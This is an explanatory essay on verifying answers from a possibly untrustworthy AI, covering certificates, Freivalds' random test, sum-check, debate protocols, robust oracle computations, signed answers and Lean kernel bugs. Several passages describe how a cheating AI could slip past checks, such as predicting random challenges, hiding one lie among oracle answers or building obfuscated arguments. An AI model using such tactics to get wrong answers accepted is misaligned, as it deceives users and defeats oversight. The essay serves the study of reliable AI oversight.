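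The checker starts from 3⁵ = 243. It then squares repeatedly, and keeps only the remainder on division by 641:

| Power of 3 | 3⁵ | 3¹⁰ | 3²⁰ | 3⁴⁰ | 3⁸⁰ | 3¹⁶⁰ | 3³²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 243 | 77 | 160 | 601 | 318 | 487 | 640 |

The last remainder, 640, is equivalent to −1, so one more squaring shows that 3⁶⁴⁰ leaves the remainder 1.

Let *p* be any prime factor of 641. When we divide by *p* instead of 641, 3³²⁰ is still equivalent to −1 and 3⁶⁴⁰ to 1. Let *k* be the smallest positive power for which 3ᵏ is equivalent to 1. Then *k* divides 640 but not 320, so *k* must be a multiple of 128. By a theorem of Fermat, *k* also divides *p* − 1, so *p* is at least 129. But if 641 were not prime, it would have a prime factor no larger than its square root, which is about 25. So 641 is prime.

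Trying every possible factor up to 25 would be easier for a number this small, but it would be hopeless for a prime of a hundred digits, where the repeated squaring would take only a few hundred steps. The hard part is factorising enough of the number one less than the prime. HOL Light gets the factors from an outside program, PARI/GP, and then uses them to prove the result itself.

### Multipliers that prove a maximum

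Optimality claims have equally neat certificates when the constraints are linear. Suppose that an AI has to make 3*x* + 2*y* as large as possible under three constraints:

- *x* + *y* ≤ 4
- *x* + 3*y* ≤ 6
- *x* ≤ 3

The AI reports a maximum of 11, at *x* = 3 and *y* = 1. Substitution confirms that this point obeys all three constraints and gives 9 + 2 = 11. To show that no permitted point does better, the AI also returns one multiplier for each constraint: 2, 0 and 1. The user multiplies each constraint by its number and adds the results:

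2(*x* + *y*) + 0(*x* + 3*y*) + 1*x* ≤ 2 · 4 + 0 · 6 + 1 · 3

The left side simplifies to 3*x* + 2*y* and the right side to 11, so 3*x* + 2*y* is at most 11 at every permitted point. The user has proved this without searching through the points.

The multipliers must not be negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. With this rule, a hostile AI cannot prove that a lower value is the maximum. It could offer the permitted point *x* = 3, *y* = ½, which gives 10, but it would then need multipliers that prove 3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 10. No such multipliers exist, because the point (3, 1) gives 11.

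Valid certificates always exist for problems of this type because of Farkas's lemma. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some combination of them is plainly false, such as 1 < 0. Harrison describes a fast implementation of this check as essential to Flyspeck, the project to formally prove the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack equal balls.

Some claims about curved quantities have similar certificates. For example, it is hard to see at a glance that 23*x*² + 6*xy* + 3*y*² − 20*x* + 5 is never negative. Harrison's certificate rewrites it as

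5(2*x* − 1)² + 3(*x* + *y*)²,

and squares cannot be negative. The user only has to multiply out the brackets.

Small changes to the question can make the certificates much larger. If *x* must be a whole number and 2*x* ≤ 3, the largest possible *x* is 1, but a multiplier of ½ proves only that *x* ≤ 1.5. The certificate needs an extra step that rounds the limit down, and a large problem may need very many such steps. For polynomial equations, the multipliers are themselves polynomials and can be huge. Harrison reports that solving these problems with HOL Light's own simple program often took less computation than checking an outside tool's work.

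### Refuting a set of clauses

For logical formulas, the certificate of absence is a short chain of deductions. Take four conditions on *x* and *y*, each of which may be true or false. The sign ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

1. *x* ∨ *y*
2. *x* ∨ ¬*y*
3. ¬*x* ∨ *y*
4. ¬*x* ∨ ¬*y*

An AI reports that no choice of *x* and *y* satisfies all four. With two variables there are only four choices, so a user could try each one. With 100 variables there would be about 10³⁰. The AI therefore returns two further lines, each with hints that name the lines it depends on:

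5. *x* (from 1 and 2)
6. contradiction (from 5, 3 and 4)

To check line 5, the user supposes that *x* is false. Line 1 then requires *y* to be true and line 2 requires it to be false, which is impossible, so *x* must be true. To check line 6, the user takes *x* as true. Line 3 then requires *y* to be true and line 4 requires it to be false, so no values of *x* and *y* satisfy lines 1 to 4.

The hints save the checker from searching for the lines that matter, and they don't have to be trusted. If the AI gave a wrong hint, the deduction would fail and the checker would reject it. If line 4 were missing from the problem, *x* and *y* could both be true, and no sequence of valid steps would end in a contradiction.

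Real refutations can be very long. In 2013 Harrison reported that a proof assistant often took longer to check one than the solver had taken to find it, though usually not much longer. For formulas that alternate between "for some value" and "for every value", checking was sometimes slower by several orders of magnitude. These figures are old and partly reflect how slowly proof assistants ran, but they show that a certificate does not always save time. It may still be worth having, because the solver no longer needs to be trusted.

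### Seventy million witnesses

The difference in difficulty between showing that something exists and ruling it out is especially large for sorting networks. A *sorting network* puts a fixed number of inputs in order by a fixed sequence of comparisons. Each comparator takes the values at two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Four inputs need five comparators, for example between positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, and then 2 and 3. A network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones sorts everything, so checking a network takes 16 tests for four inputs and 512 for nine.

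People had long known of a sorting network that handles nine inputs with 25 comparators. Proving that 25 is the minimum required ruling out every network with 24. Each of the 24 positions can hold any of 36 comparators, which gives about 10³⁷ sequences.

Luís Cruz-Filipe, Peter Schneider-Kamp and their collaborators reduced this number by building up partial networks one comparator at a time and discarding the redundant ones. A partial network B is redundant if there is another of the same size, A, whose possible outputs are all possible outputs of B too, after some relabelling of the positions. If B can grow into a full sorting network of a certain size, then A can too. The search can therefore drop B. Finding such pairs took most of the computation. At its peak the search held about 18 million partial networks, with up to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ pairs to compare and 362,880 relabellings for each. The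 whole computation used more than ten years of processor time, spread over a cluster.

Whenever the program found a redundant network, it recorded A, B and the relabelling. In *Optimizing a Certified Proof Checker for a Large-Scale Computer-Generated Proof*, Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp (2015) report nearly 70 million of these witnesses, totalling 27 gigabytes. A checker can confirm each one directly, without searching for pairs or relabellings.

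A proof in the proof assistant Coq shows that the checker's conclusions are right whatever the record contains. If an entry is false, the checker ignores it and keeps the network that the entry would have removed, so a corrupted record can at worst stop the checker from reaching a conclusion.

Even so, the first version of the checker would have needed an estimated 20 years for the nine-input case. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp rearranged the record so that the checker could remove all the redundant networks in one pass, and made other savings in time and memory. The check then took about a week on one machine. The record's usefulness thus depended on the arrangement of the witnesses as well as their number. A user who asks an AI for a certificate can reasonably ask for one that suits the checker.

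### Tasks with no known certificate

All these examples have a specification that defines a correct answer. Many questions people ask AI systems have no such specification, or depend on facts that are unavailable.

A forecast is an example of missing facts. Suppose an AI gives a 70% chance that a certain company will fail within a year. Nothing the AI returns today can prove this, because the outcome has not happened yet. The user can check the arithmetic behind the forecast, but not whether the future will resemble the data. Even the outcome will show little, since a 70% chance is compatible with either result. Over several hundred forecasts, the user could check whether events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. But a good record would not be proof, since a strategic source could have one too.

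Claims about the present or past can have the same defect. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) and the discussion below it give several examples. One is a paper that reports the role of a protein in inflammation after skull surgery. A reader can look for bad statistics or clumsily invented data, but cannot confirm from the paper alone that the result is right. In another, a hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product, and the product fails. A worker may be unable to find out, even afterwards, whether their own part was at fault.

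Strategic advice has a certificate in principle if the rules are fixed. To prove that a move in a board game wins, an AI could list a winning answer to every reply the opponent might make. If the opponent has 30 possible replies at each of ten turns, that list covers about 6 × 10¹⁴ lines of play. The formulas that alternate between "some" and "every" have the same structure, which helps explain why they are so hard to certify. In business or diplomacy, nobody can list all the other side's possible moves, so the advice rests on a judgement about which ones matter.

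Value judgements lack even a specification of a correct answer. Wentworth considers a shopper who wants the refrigerator that is best by their own long-term values. An AI might supply a formally valid proof that a certain model is best, but the proof would have to assume something about the shopper's values, and a shopper who does not fully understand those values cannot tell whether the assumptions are right. A commenter objected that calling this a hard problem in the sense of complexity theory is misleading. Computer scientists can describe a slow method for even very hard formal problems, but nobody can describe any method, however slow, that would pick the right refrigerator. The objection is correct, and it makes the difficulty worse, because more computing power would not help without a definite problem to solve.

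The claim that a program has no hidden flaw can belong to either group. If a specification defines every permitted behaviour, the claim is exact, and an AI can try to prove it. Without such a specification, "flaw" has no fixed meaning. Wentworth doubts that specifications solve the problem in practice, because writing down exactly what a program should do can take as much work as writing the program. Someone who outsources code may also not know what they want in enough detail. Trying still has some benefit. McConnell and colleagues report that Mehlhorn and Näher, when designing checkers for LEDA, discovered assumptions missing from their own specifications, for example that a graph has no isolated nodes.

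The opposite claim, that a program *does* have a flaw, is much easier to certify. The certificate is an input that makes the program misbehave, and the user can check it by running the program on that input. An AI can prove each flaw it reports this way, but even a long list of proven flaws does not show that the AI has reported them all.

### Whether checking is easier than finding

People who hope to delegate work to capable AI often rely on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding it. Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks this idea explains much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. On Wentworth's reading, Christiano believes that checking solutions is generally easy, so delegation works in general and people could hand most AI safety research to AI systems.

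Wentworth rejects this, citing household goods. According to Wentworth, close study of a randomly chosen keyboard, chair or refrigerator usually reveals faults the buyer never noticed. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers do not see. Wentworth expects AI-written safety research to have the same kind of fault, because the people who order it do not know what to look for.

Several commenters replied that Wentworth was attacking a stronger claim than the one that matters. Checking a refrigerator thoroughly may be hard, but it is far easier than designing one. One commenter added that people gain enormously by relying on others' work, and that closer study of popular products more often reveals clever features than hidden faults. The two sides are partly judging different things, since a buyer can be much better off with a flawed refrigerator than with none. This supports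 delegation when the flaws are tolerable, but the argument is much weaker for an AI that may choose its flaws, or for work where one unnoticed flaw could be disastrous.

For formal problems, checking an answer never has to be harder than finding one if the user may check by any method, because they can always solve the problem again and compare. But this doesn't help much if the user couldn't have solved the problem in the first place. They need checking to be *much* easier than finding, and for that they normally need a certificate. McConnell and colleagues explain that without one, checking a yes-or-no answer is about as hard as finding it. If a checker could quickly tell whether a bare "yes" or "no" is right, anyone could solve the problem just as quickly by giving the checker both answers and keeping the one it accepts.

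An answer can be easier to check than to find when it carries more information. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP have no fast solution. If they are right, those problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. But NP is defined as the class of problems where a "yes" is easy to check, so this doesn't show how many of the questions people care about belong to it.

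McConnell and colleagues also prove, more generally, that any deterministic program with a formal proof of correctness can be made certifying. Its certificate consists of the program's text, the proof and a record of the run, and the checker verifies the proof and replays the run. They find this reassuring because it means that a designer looking for a certificate is not attempting the impossible. But they admit that the construction is not a practical way to make certificates, because people turn to certificates when they cannot get a proof of correctness. Replaying the run also takes about as long as the run itself, so the user gains confidence in the answer but saves no work.

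In other cases, finding is easier than checking. Anyone can write a program that stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no method can decide for every program whether it stops. Similarly, a computer can easily multiply two large primes, but someone who sees only the product may be unable to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. In both cases the author works with material they understand, while the checker must handle any program or number they are given.

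Whoever multiplied the two primes could have removed the difficulty by handing them over, with a certificate that each is prime. Whoever wrote a program could often supply a proof that it stops. So users don't need to be able to judge every possible answer. They can insist on answers that come with a certificate and send back the rest, as a good code reviewer sends back code that is too hard to follow. Commenters on Wentworth's post recommended this policy, but one noted that a reviewer who has overlooked something and feels confident will not ask for an explanation. The policy is safest where the certificate is formal, because a sound checker will not accept an invalid one.

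It also means giving up every good answer that the AI can't supply a certificate for. Christiano acknowledges this drawback in the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. Suppose an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it because they don't understand it. Christiano points out that if they always refuse, they permanently rule out a large part of what their AI could do.

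## Interactive proofs, and answers that depend on human judgement

The checkers described so far read a fixed certificate and give the same result every time. A user who can question the AI and make random choices can check some answers that have no known short certificate, but with a small chance of accepting a wrong answer.

### A random test for a matrix product

Suppose an AI multiplies two square tables of numbers, or matrices, *A* and *B*, and reports that the product is *C*. Each matrix has *n* rows and *n* columns. Recomputing the product by the schoolbook method takes *n*³ multiplications, which is a trillion for *n* = 10,000. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper test in 1977:

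1. Choose a column *r* of *n* random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, and then multiply *A* by the result.
3. Multiply *C* by *r*, and reject *C* if the two results differ.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes *n*² multiplications, so one trial takes 3*n*², or 300 million. Twenty trials take 6 billion, which is 0.6% of the work of recomputing the product.

A correct answer always passes. If *C* is wrong, then *AB* − *C* has at least one nonzero entry *e*. The test can miss the error only if the row containing *e*, multiplied by *r*, gives zero. Whatever the other random bits are, switching the bit that multiplies *e* changes this product by *e*, so the product is zero for at most one of the bit's two values. A single trial therefore misses the error with probability at most ½. Twenty independent trials all miss it with probability at most 1/2²⁰, about one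 in a million, even if only one of the 100 million entries of *C* is wrong.

A random test is sound only if the AI cannot predict the random choices, so the AI must deliver *C* before the user chooses *r*. If the AI knew that the third and eighth bits of *r* would both be 1, it could add 1 to the third entry of some row of *C* and subtract 1 from the eighth. The two errors would cancel, and the test would pass. The certificate for a greatest common divisor needed no such precaution, because no choice of numbers could make that checker accept a wrong answer.

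### The sum-check protocol

In an *interactive proof*, a strong party called the *prover* answers a series of questions from a weak party called the *verifier*. Here the AI is the prover and the user is the verifier. One of the most useful is the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised in 1990. It lets the user confirm the sum of a polynomial over all combinations of 0 and 1 values for its variables without adding up the terms.

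Let *g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + 2*xy* + *y*, with all arithmetic done modulo 101 (keeping only the remainder after division by 101). The four values of *g* are 0, 1, 1 and 4, so the sum is 6. A user could easily add four numbers, but the method is the same when there are too many to add.

The AI first claims that the sum is 6. It then sends a polynomial in *x* alone, which should be *g*(*x*, 0) + *g*(*x*, 1) = 4*x* + 1. The user confirms that its values at 0 and 1 add to the claimed sum, and then picks a random number from 0 to 100 as a challenge, say *x* = 5. The polynomial's value there is 21, so the AI must show that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 21. It sends a polynomial in *y*, which should be *g*(5, *y*) = 5 + 11*y*. The user checks it the same way and picks a second random challenge, say *y* = 7. Finally, the user computes *g*(5, 7) directly and compares it with the value of the AI's last polynomial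 at *y* = 7.

The table follows an honest AI and one that falsely claims a sum of 7.

| Step | Honest AI, claimed sum 6 | Cheating AI, claimed sum 7 |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 4*x* + 1 | 5*x* + 1 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| Value at the challenge *x* = 5 | 21 | 26 |
| Second message | 5 + 11*y* | 5 + 16*y* |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 5 + 16 = 21 | 5 + 21 = 26 |
| Value at the challenge *y* = 7 | 82 | 117, which leaves 16 |
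| User's own value of *g*(5, 7) | 82, so accept | 82, so reject |

The cheating AI passes every check until the last. It cannot send the true first message, because the values of 4*x* + 1 at 0 and 1 do not add up to 7. It has to send a different straight line, and two different lines agree at no more than one of the 101 possible challenges. Unless the user picks that one, the AI must defend a new false claim in the second round, where it again has at most one chance in 101. Its overall chance of success is therefore at most 2/101, or about 2%.

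The user can make this chance as small as they like by choosing a larger prime. For a polynomial with *v* variables, none raised to a power above *d*, the chance is at most *vd*/*p*, where *p* is the prime. With 100 variables, no power above 3 and a prime near 2⁶¹, a cheat succeeds less than once in 10¹⁵ attempts. The sum then has about 10³⁰ terms, but the user needs only 100 rounds and one evaluation of *g*.

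This lets the user check that a logical formula has no satisfying assignment. Nobody knows a kind of short certificate that always works for this claim. The user first turns the formula into a polynomial, writing "*x* and *y*" as *xy*, "not *x*" as 1 − *x*, and "*x* or *y*" as *x* + *y* − *xy*. The polynomial equals 1 for each satisfying assignment and 0 for every other, so its sum over all assignments is the number of satisfying ones. The AI then uses sum-check to prove that this number is 0, working modulo a prime larger than the total number of assignments so that no other possible count leaves the remainder 0.

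### What interactive proofs can establish

Adi Shamir extended this method to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. The class includes deciding whether a move wins a board game of limited length, so an AI could prove that its advice is right without listing a reply to every line of play. The gain over ordinary certificates depends on the user asking random questions. If the AI could predict every question, it could write out the whole conversation beforehand as an ordinary certificate, and the method would only work for problems in NP.

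These theorems put no limit on the prover's work. In the formula example, even a very capable AI could not feasibly add up 10³⁰ terms directly. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) therefore uses *doubly efficient* proofs, in which an honest prover needs only polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the question. Soundness must still hold against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power.

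A protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum achieves this for many ordinary computations. The user's work grows with the length of the input and the number of steps that must be done in sequence, but only very slowly with the total number of steps. The protocol therefore saves the most work on computations that many processors could do in parallel.

Chen and colleagues also use *arguments*, which give a weaker guarantee than proofs. An argument is a protocol that is sound only against provers with limited computing power, usually because cheating would require breaking some cryptography. Arguments can be much shorter than proofs, but a user who accepts one from an AI more capable than any human cryptographer also assumes that the AI has not found a way to break the cryptography.

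### Computations that consult an oracle

Many answers depend on something that no program can work out by itself, such as a lawyer's opinion or the contents of a database. Theorists call such an outside source an *oracle* and count how often a computation queries it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the computation as a plan in natural language and each oracle query as a question to a person.

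Chen and colleagues give the example of a long contract that is acceptable only if a human judge would approve every passage. Suppose it has 1,000 passages, and an AI reports what a lawyer would say about each. The user wants to confirm the overall verdict while paying the lawyer to read only a few passages.

Sum-check does not help when the answer depends on human judgement, because it ends with the user evaluating a polynomial at a point like *x* = 5, even if *x* originally stood for yes or no. The polynomial has a value there, but a lawyer can judge only actual passages, and none corresponds to that point.

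Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that no other method works for every computation either. The difficulty is that an AI can change one oracle answer and do the rest of its work honestly. Everything it sends is then what an honest AI would send if the oracle had given that answer, so the user can discover the change only by putting that question to the oracle. If the AI falsely reports that the lawyer would approve one bad passage, a user who has the lawyer read 50 random passages will miss it 95% of the time.

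Barbara and colleagues showed that, for some computations of *t* steps that consult a random oracle, the user needs a number of oracle queries proportional to *t*, about as many as running the whole computation would take. This limit holds even if the user questions the AI at length, the proof is longer, or the AI is assumed to have limited computing power. To make fewer queries, the user has to assume something more about the computation or the other parties.

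### Debate between two provers

A second AI can be added to look for the false answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method, called *debate*, in 2018. Two AIs defend opposite claims, and a human judges which one is right. In the contract example, the second AI points to passage 417, and the lawyer reads only that passage. If the passage is bad, the first AI loses.

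The judge needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a computation built from simple operations called gates, each with two inputs and one output. The first AI, Alice, writes down the output of every gate. The second, Bob, either accepts this record or names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate and Alice's values for its output and two inputs, and checks whether the output follows from the inputs. A correct record has no faulty gate for Bob to name, but if Alice's final result is wrong, at least one gate must be wrong, so an honest Bob can name it.

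For a computation with *s* gates, the judge reads log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or 33 bits for a billion gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits when the result depends on all *n* input bits.

Debate still works when the computation consults an oracle, but it requires a trustworthy opponent. Chen and colleagues say it assumes that both AIs have the right incentives, that they are equally capable, and that one of them is truthful. They find the last assumption especially worrying. Irving and colleagues had already noted that this assumption depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

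Sometimes refuting is harder, because a dishonest debater can give an argument with so many steps that the opponent knows the conclusion is false but cannot find the faulty step. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) deals with it by penalising arguments that a small error could overturn.

In their main example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 correct papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 are false. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and will expose her with probability at least ¼. If Alice says that only 50 support the claim, a single false paper among them may change the result, and Bob might have to check them all. Under the rules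 of Li and colleagues, Bob can point out that this argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

The debate continues in the same way inside the paper that Bob picks, until it reaches a question simple enough for a person to answer. If each claim divides into 99 parts and the debate goes three levels deep, there are about 970,000 final questions. A single debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/4³, or 1/64, so about 300 debates raise the chance above 99%. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions. They also proved that an honest debater wins whatever the other debater does, apart from a small chance of missing the lie. The drawback is that Alice cannot defend true claims whose only support is a narrow majority.

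### One prover and a robust computation

The user may not need an opponent if a false result requires many false answers. Chen and colleagues call a computation *ε-robust* if, for every input, its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The definition allows for cases where an altered answer changes the later questions to the oracle.

Their simplest protocol for such computations has three stages:

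1. The AI runs the computation and records every oracle question and answer. It sends the user a *hash* of the record, a short fingerprint that commits it to the whole.
2. The AI gives a short cryptographic argument that it holds a record matching this hash, and that the computation, given the recorded answers, asks the recorded questions and produces the claimed output.
3. The user chooses 2/ε entries at random. The AI reveals them, and the user puts those questions to the real oracle.

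If the claimed output is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be false. The chance that 2/ε random entries include none of them is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 14%. For ε = 5%, the user asks 40 questions, however many answers the record contains. With 200 questions, the chance of missing every false answer falls to about one in 28,000, leaving aside the chance that the AI breaks the cryptography.

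The same random testing gave little protection against one well-placed lie when the user had a list of separate answers. It works here because one lie can no longer change the result.

Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, replace the conversation with one short proof, which the AI sends and can extend as the computation continues. The user checks the proof with a number of queries proportional to λ/ε, where λ sets the level of security, and the chance of accepting a false result is negligible. Their definition of robustness also applies to one input at a time, so a computation can be robust on some inputs but not others. It requires only that, if the claimed result is false, every run leading to it contains at least a fraction ε of false answers.

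The user in this scheme must keep secret the key that determines which answers the check looks up. Goldwasser and Kalai show why with a program that asks the oracle a series of yes-or-no questions and outputs the more common answer. Suppose the program asks 1,000 questions, and a public checker that makes no random choices looks up only 50 of the answers. When all 1,000 answers are "yes", the checker accepts a proof that the output is "yes". If the 950 answers it does not look up were "no" instead, it would get the same 50 answers and accept the same proof, even though the correct output would be "no".

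Their theorem makes this precise for checkers whose published setup data is much shorter than the question. If the checker is public, makes no random choices and looks up far fewer than *Q* answers, there is an oracle for which an AI can get the checker to accept a false but robust claim. The AI can do this by choosing which question to answer after seeing the setup data, and requiring longer proofs does not prevent it. The user can avoid the problem by making random choices during a conversation or by hiding them in a key.

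### Which judgements are robust

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgement. People make mistakes, so a result that one mistaken answer could overturn means little anyway. The researchers leave open which realistic tasks are robust.

A user can most plausibly check an answer that depends on human judgement when it combines many small judgements and the reported result is well above what the user needs. Suppose an AI translates 10,000 sentences and reports which ones bilingual readers would approve, 80% in total, and the user needs at least 70%. If the true figure is below 70%, more than 10% of the reported judgements are false. The user can then ask readers about 50 random sentences, and the chance that this sample contains no false report is less than 1%.

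The contract is different because one harmful passage makes it unacceptable, so one false report out of 1,000 can change the verdict. That makes ε smaller than 0.1% and 2/ε larger than 2,000, which is twice the number of passages, so the user would do better to have the lawyer read everything. The same problem arises in a security review and in any argument where every step must hold. A hostile AI could also do great damage in these tasks with one false answer.

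Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer, could make many tasks robust. This helps against accidental mistakes, which are scattered over many passages, but it does little for the contract, because an AI can put all its false answers on the passage that matters. If nine lawyers judge each passage, the AI can get one bad passage approved by misreporting five of the 9,000 answers. The computation therefore tolerates only four false answers in 9,000, so 2/ε is 4,500.

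Even a robust computation gives only the result that follows from the oracle's true answers. If all the lawyers overlook the same trick in a contract, every check in this section will confirm their mistaken verdict.

### Signed answers

For tasks where one answer can decide the result, the oracle can sign its answers. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with a matching public key. Goldwasser and Kalai have the oracle sign each question together with its answer. The AI then proves that it carried out the computation using only answers with valid signatures. The user does not have to consult the oracle, and the computation does not have to be robust. Anyone else, such as an auditor, can check the same proof later.

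The signer becomes part of the trusted base. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) state that the signer must sign only genuine answers and keep the key private. In one of their examples, an AI drafts an assessment of whether an employee is fit to work at heights, and a physician signs the medical judgements that the assessment depends on. In another, a laboratory signs its measurements of a drug candidate that an AI designed.

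Signatures also protect confidential data, so the employer can learn that the employee is fit for the work without seeing any medical records. Chiesa and colleagues proved that this kind of privacy is impossible in general without signatures or some other assumption, even in a debate. If the user has to question the oracle, the questions can reveal the secret. For example, nobody can ask a laboratory to test a molecule without revealing the molecule.

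The scheme saves the user's time but not the signer's. The lawyer has to judge and sign all 1,000 passages, because an AI cannot predict a signature. In a debate or a spot check, by contrast, an AI can predict most of the lawyer's answers, and the lawyer answers only the questions that the user selects. The theorems also assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. A real person may answer differently on another day, so an AI that can ask repeatedly could keep the signature that suits its purpose best. The signer can prevent this by refusing to answer a question twice.

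A signature identifies the source of an answer but doesn't show that the answer is true. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* about programs that fetch data from the web. A system can guarantee that a report of rain in New York came from a particular site, but not that the report is true.

### A correct run and a correct answer

Allen and colleagues describe certificates showing that an output came from running a stated program on a stated input. Some rely on special hardware. Others are *succinct proofs of execution*, short cryptographic proofs that typically take much less work to verify than the program took to run. Such a proof is useful when a company says it runs one program and its customers suspect it runs another. Customers could also settle the question by repeating the run, if they had the program and enough computing power.

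If the program is a language model, the proof shows only that this model, given this prompt, produced this answer. Like a full record of the run, it gives no reason to think the answer is right.

A proof of execution shows that an answer is right when the user has independent grounds for trusting the program. The program could be an algorithm that someone has proved correct, or a checker. For example, an AI could run Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp's checker for sorting networks and send the user a short proof that the checker accepted the witnesses. This would save the user a week of computing, but the user would also have to trust the cryptography.

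The AI can also prove directly that its answer meets a stated condition, whatever program produced it. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, turns such conditions into polynomials that equal zero exactly when the condition holds. "*a* = *b*" becomes (*a* − *b*)². "And" becomes addition, since a sum of terms that are never negative is zero only if each term is zero. "Or" becomes multiplication, since a product is zero if any factor is. The condition "*a* = *b*, and *c* is 0 or 1" thus becomes

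(*a* − *b*)² + *c*²(*c* − 1)².

For *a* = *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, the polynomial is 0, so the condition holds. For *c* = 2 it is 4, so the condition fails. A cryptographic proof that the polynomial is 0 can replace the user's own calculation and keep the values of *a*, *b* and *c* secret. Gabbay adds that such a proof does not show that the formal condition was the right one to ask for.

The protocols of Chen and colleagues have a related limit, because they are designed for a user who has a description of the computation and lacks only the resources to run it. Someone who asks an AI to do something nobody knows how to do has no such description. Chen and colleagues list this case among their open problems.

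## Errors in the checker and in the statement being checked

A user who relies on a check reasons that the checker accepted the answer, so the answer is right. That inference needs three premises:

1. The checker is sound, so it never accepts a wrong answer.
2. The checker ran on the user's actual question, and the user saw its actual verdict.
3. The formal statement of the question means what the user intended.

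A user can confirm all three premises in a minute or two for the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198. Each premise is harder to establish for an AI-written proof with millions of lines, and recent cases show that each can be false.

### How a person can believe a machine-checked proof

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) imagined someone who receives computer files and hears that they contain a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof is too long to read, and Pollack asked how this person could come to believe the theorem.

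Pollack separated the question of whether every step of the proof follows the rules of the logic ("Is it a theorem?") from the question of whether the formal statement means what people say it means ("What theorem is it?"). A machine can decide the first but not the second, because the intended meaning exists only in informal language.

If a machine decides whether the steps follow, the user has to believe the machine. Pollack's solution is to recheck the finished proof with a very simple program that only confirms that each step follows a stated rule. The software that found the proof may have used elaborate searches, but the user does not need to understand them. The simple checker is much shorter than almost any serious formal proof, so someone who knows the logic can read its code and see why it works. By contrast, Pollack repeats J Moore's remark that the code of NQTHM, an early prover,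 was for a time longer than all the proofs it had checked, so a doubter would have done better to read the proofs instead.

Logicians call this requirement the *de Bruijn criterion*. A proof assistant meets it if it can write out complete proofs that a small, separate program can recheck.

To find out what the theorem means, a person has to read the formal statement, every definition it depends on directly or indirectly, and any assumptions the proof leaves unproved. Everything else in the files can be obscure, because the checker checks it. But the person reads text on a screen, while the checker works on an internal version of that text, so Pollack adds that the reader must also trust the program that translates between the two.

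Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had argued in 1979 that people can accept a machine-checked proof only on faith, since it cannot gain credibility gradually as mathematicians discuss it. Pollack replied that mathematicians can referee the checkers, write new ones, and run each other's.

### The kernel and its independent rivals

Much recent AI-written mathematics uses the proof assistant Lean. Its *kernel* is the small component that checks whether a proof is valid. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, mistakes in the programs that help users build proofs don't make Lean unsound, because the kernel checks whatever those programs produce. Users can also export a proof and check it with a separate program, even on another machine. The main separate checker is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

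In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, and both Lean's kernel and Nanoda accepted it. (The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd.) Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but the slightly outdated version that accepted the proof had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers posted a fix one hour after someone reduced the problem to a small example.

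Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, took this as evidence against storing proofs at all. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he compared a stored proof to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere in case of a breakdown, but that won't start when it is needed. He preferred an older design, in which the programming language ensures that only the kernel's rules can create a theorem, so the system does not need to keep the proof. He also knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

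Two days later, de Moura's postmortem gave some evidence on the other side. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in security to search for more mistakes in the Lean kernel, and nanoda caught all the mistakes the AI found. Nobody had met these mistakes in an ordinary proof, but a user who distrusts an AI is worried about deliberate searches in particular. A stored proof also helps that user because, as de Moura points out, the checker can run in its own process, away from any code that came with the proof.

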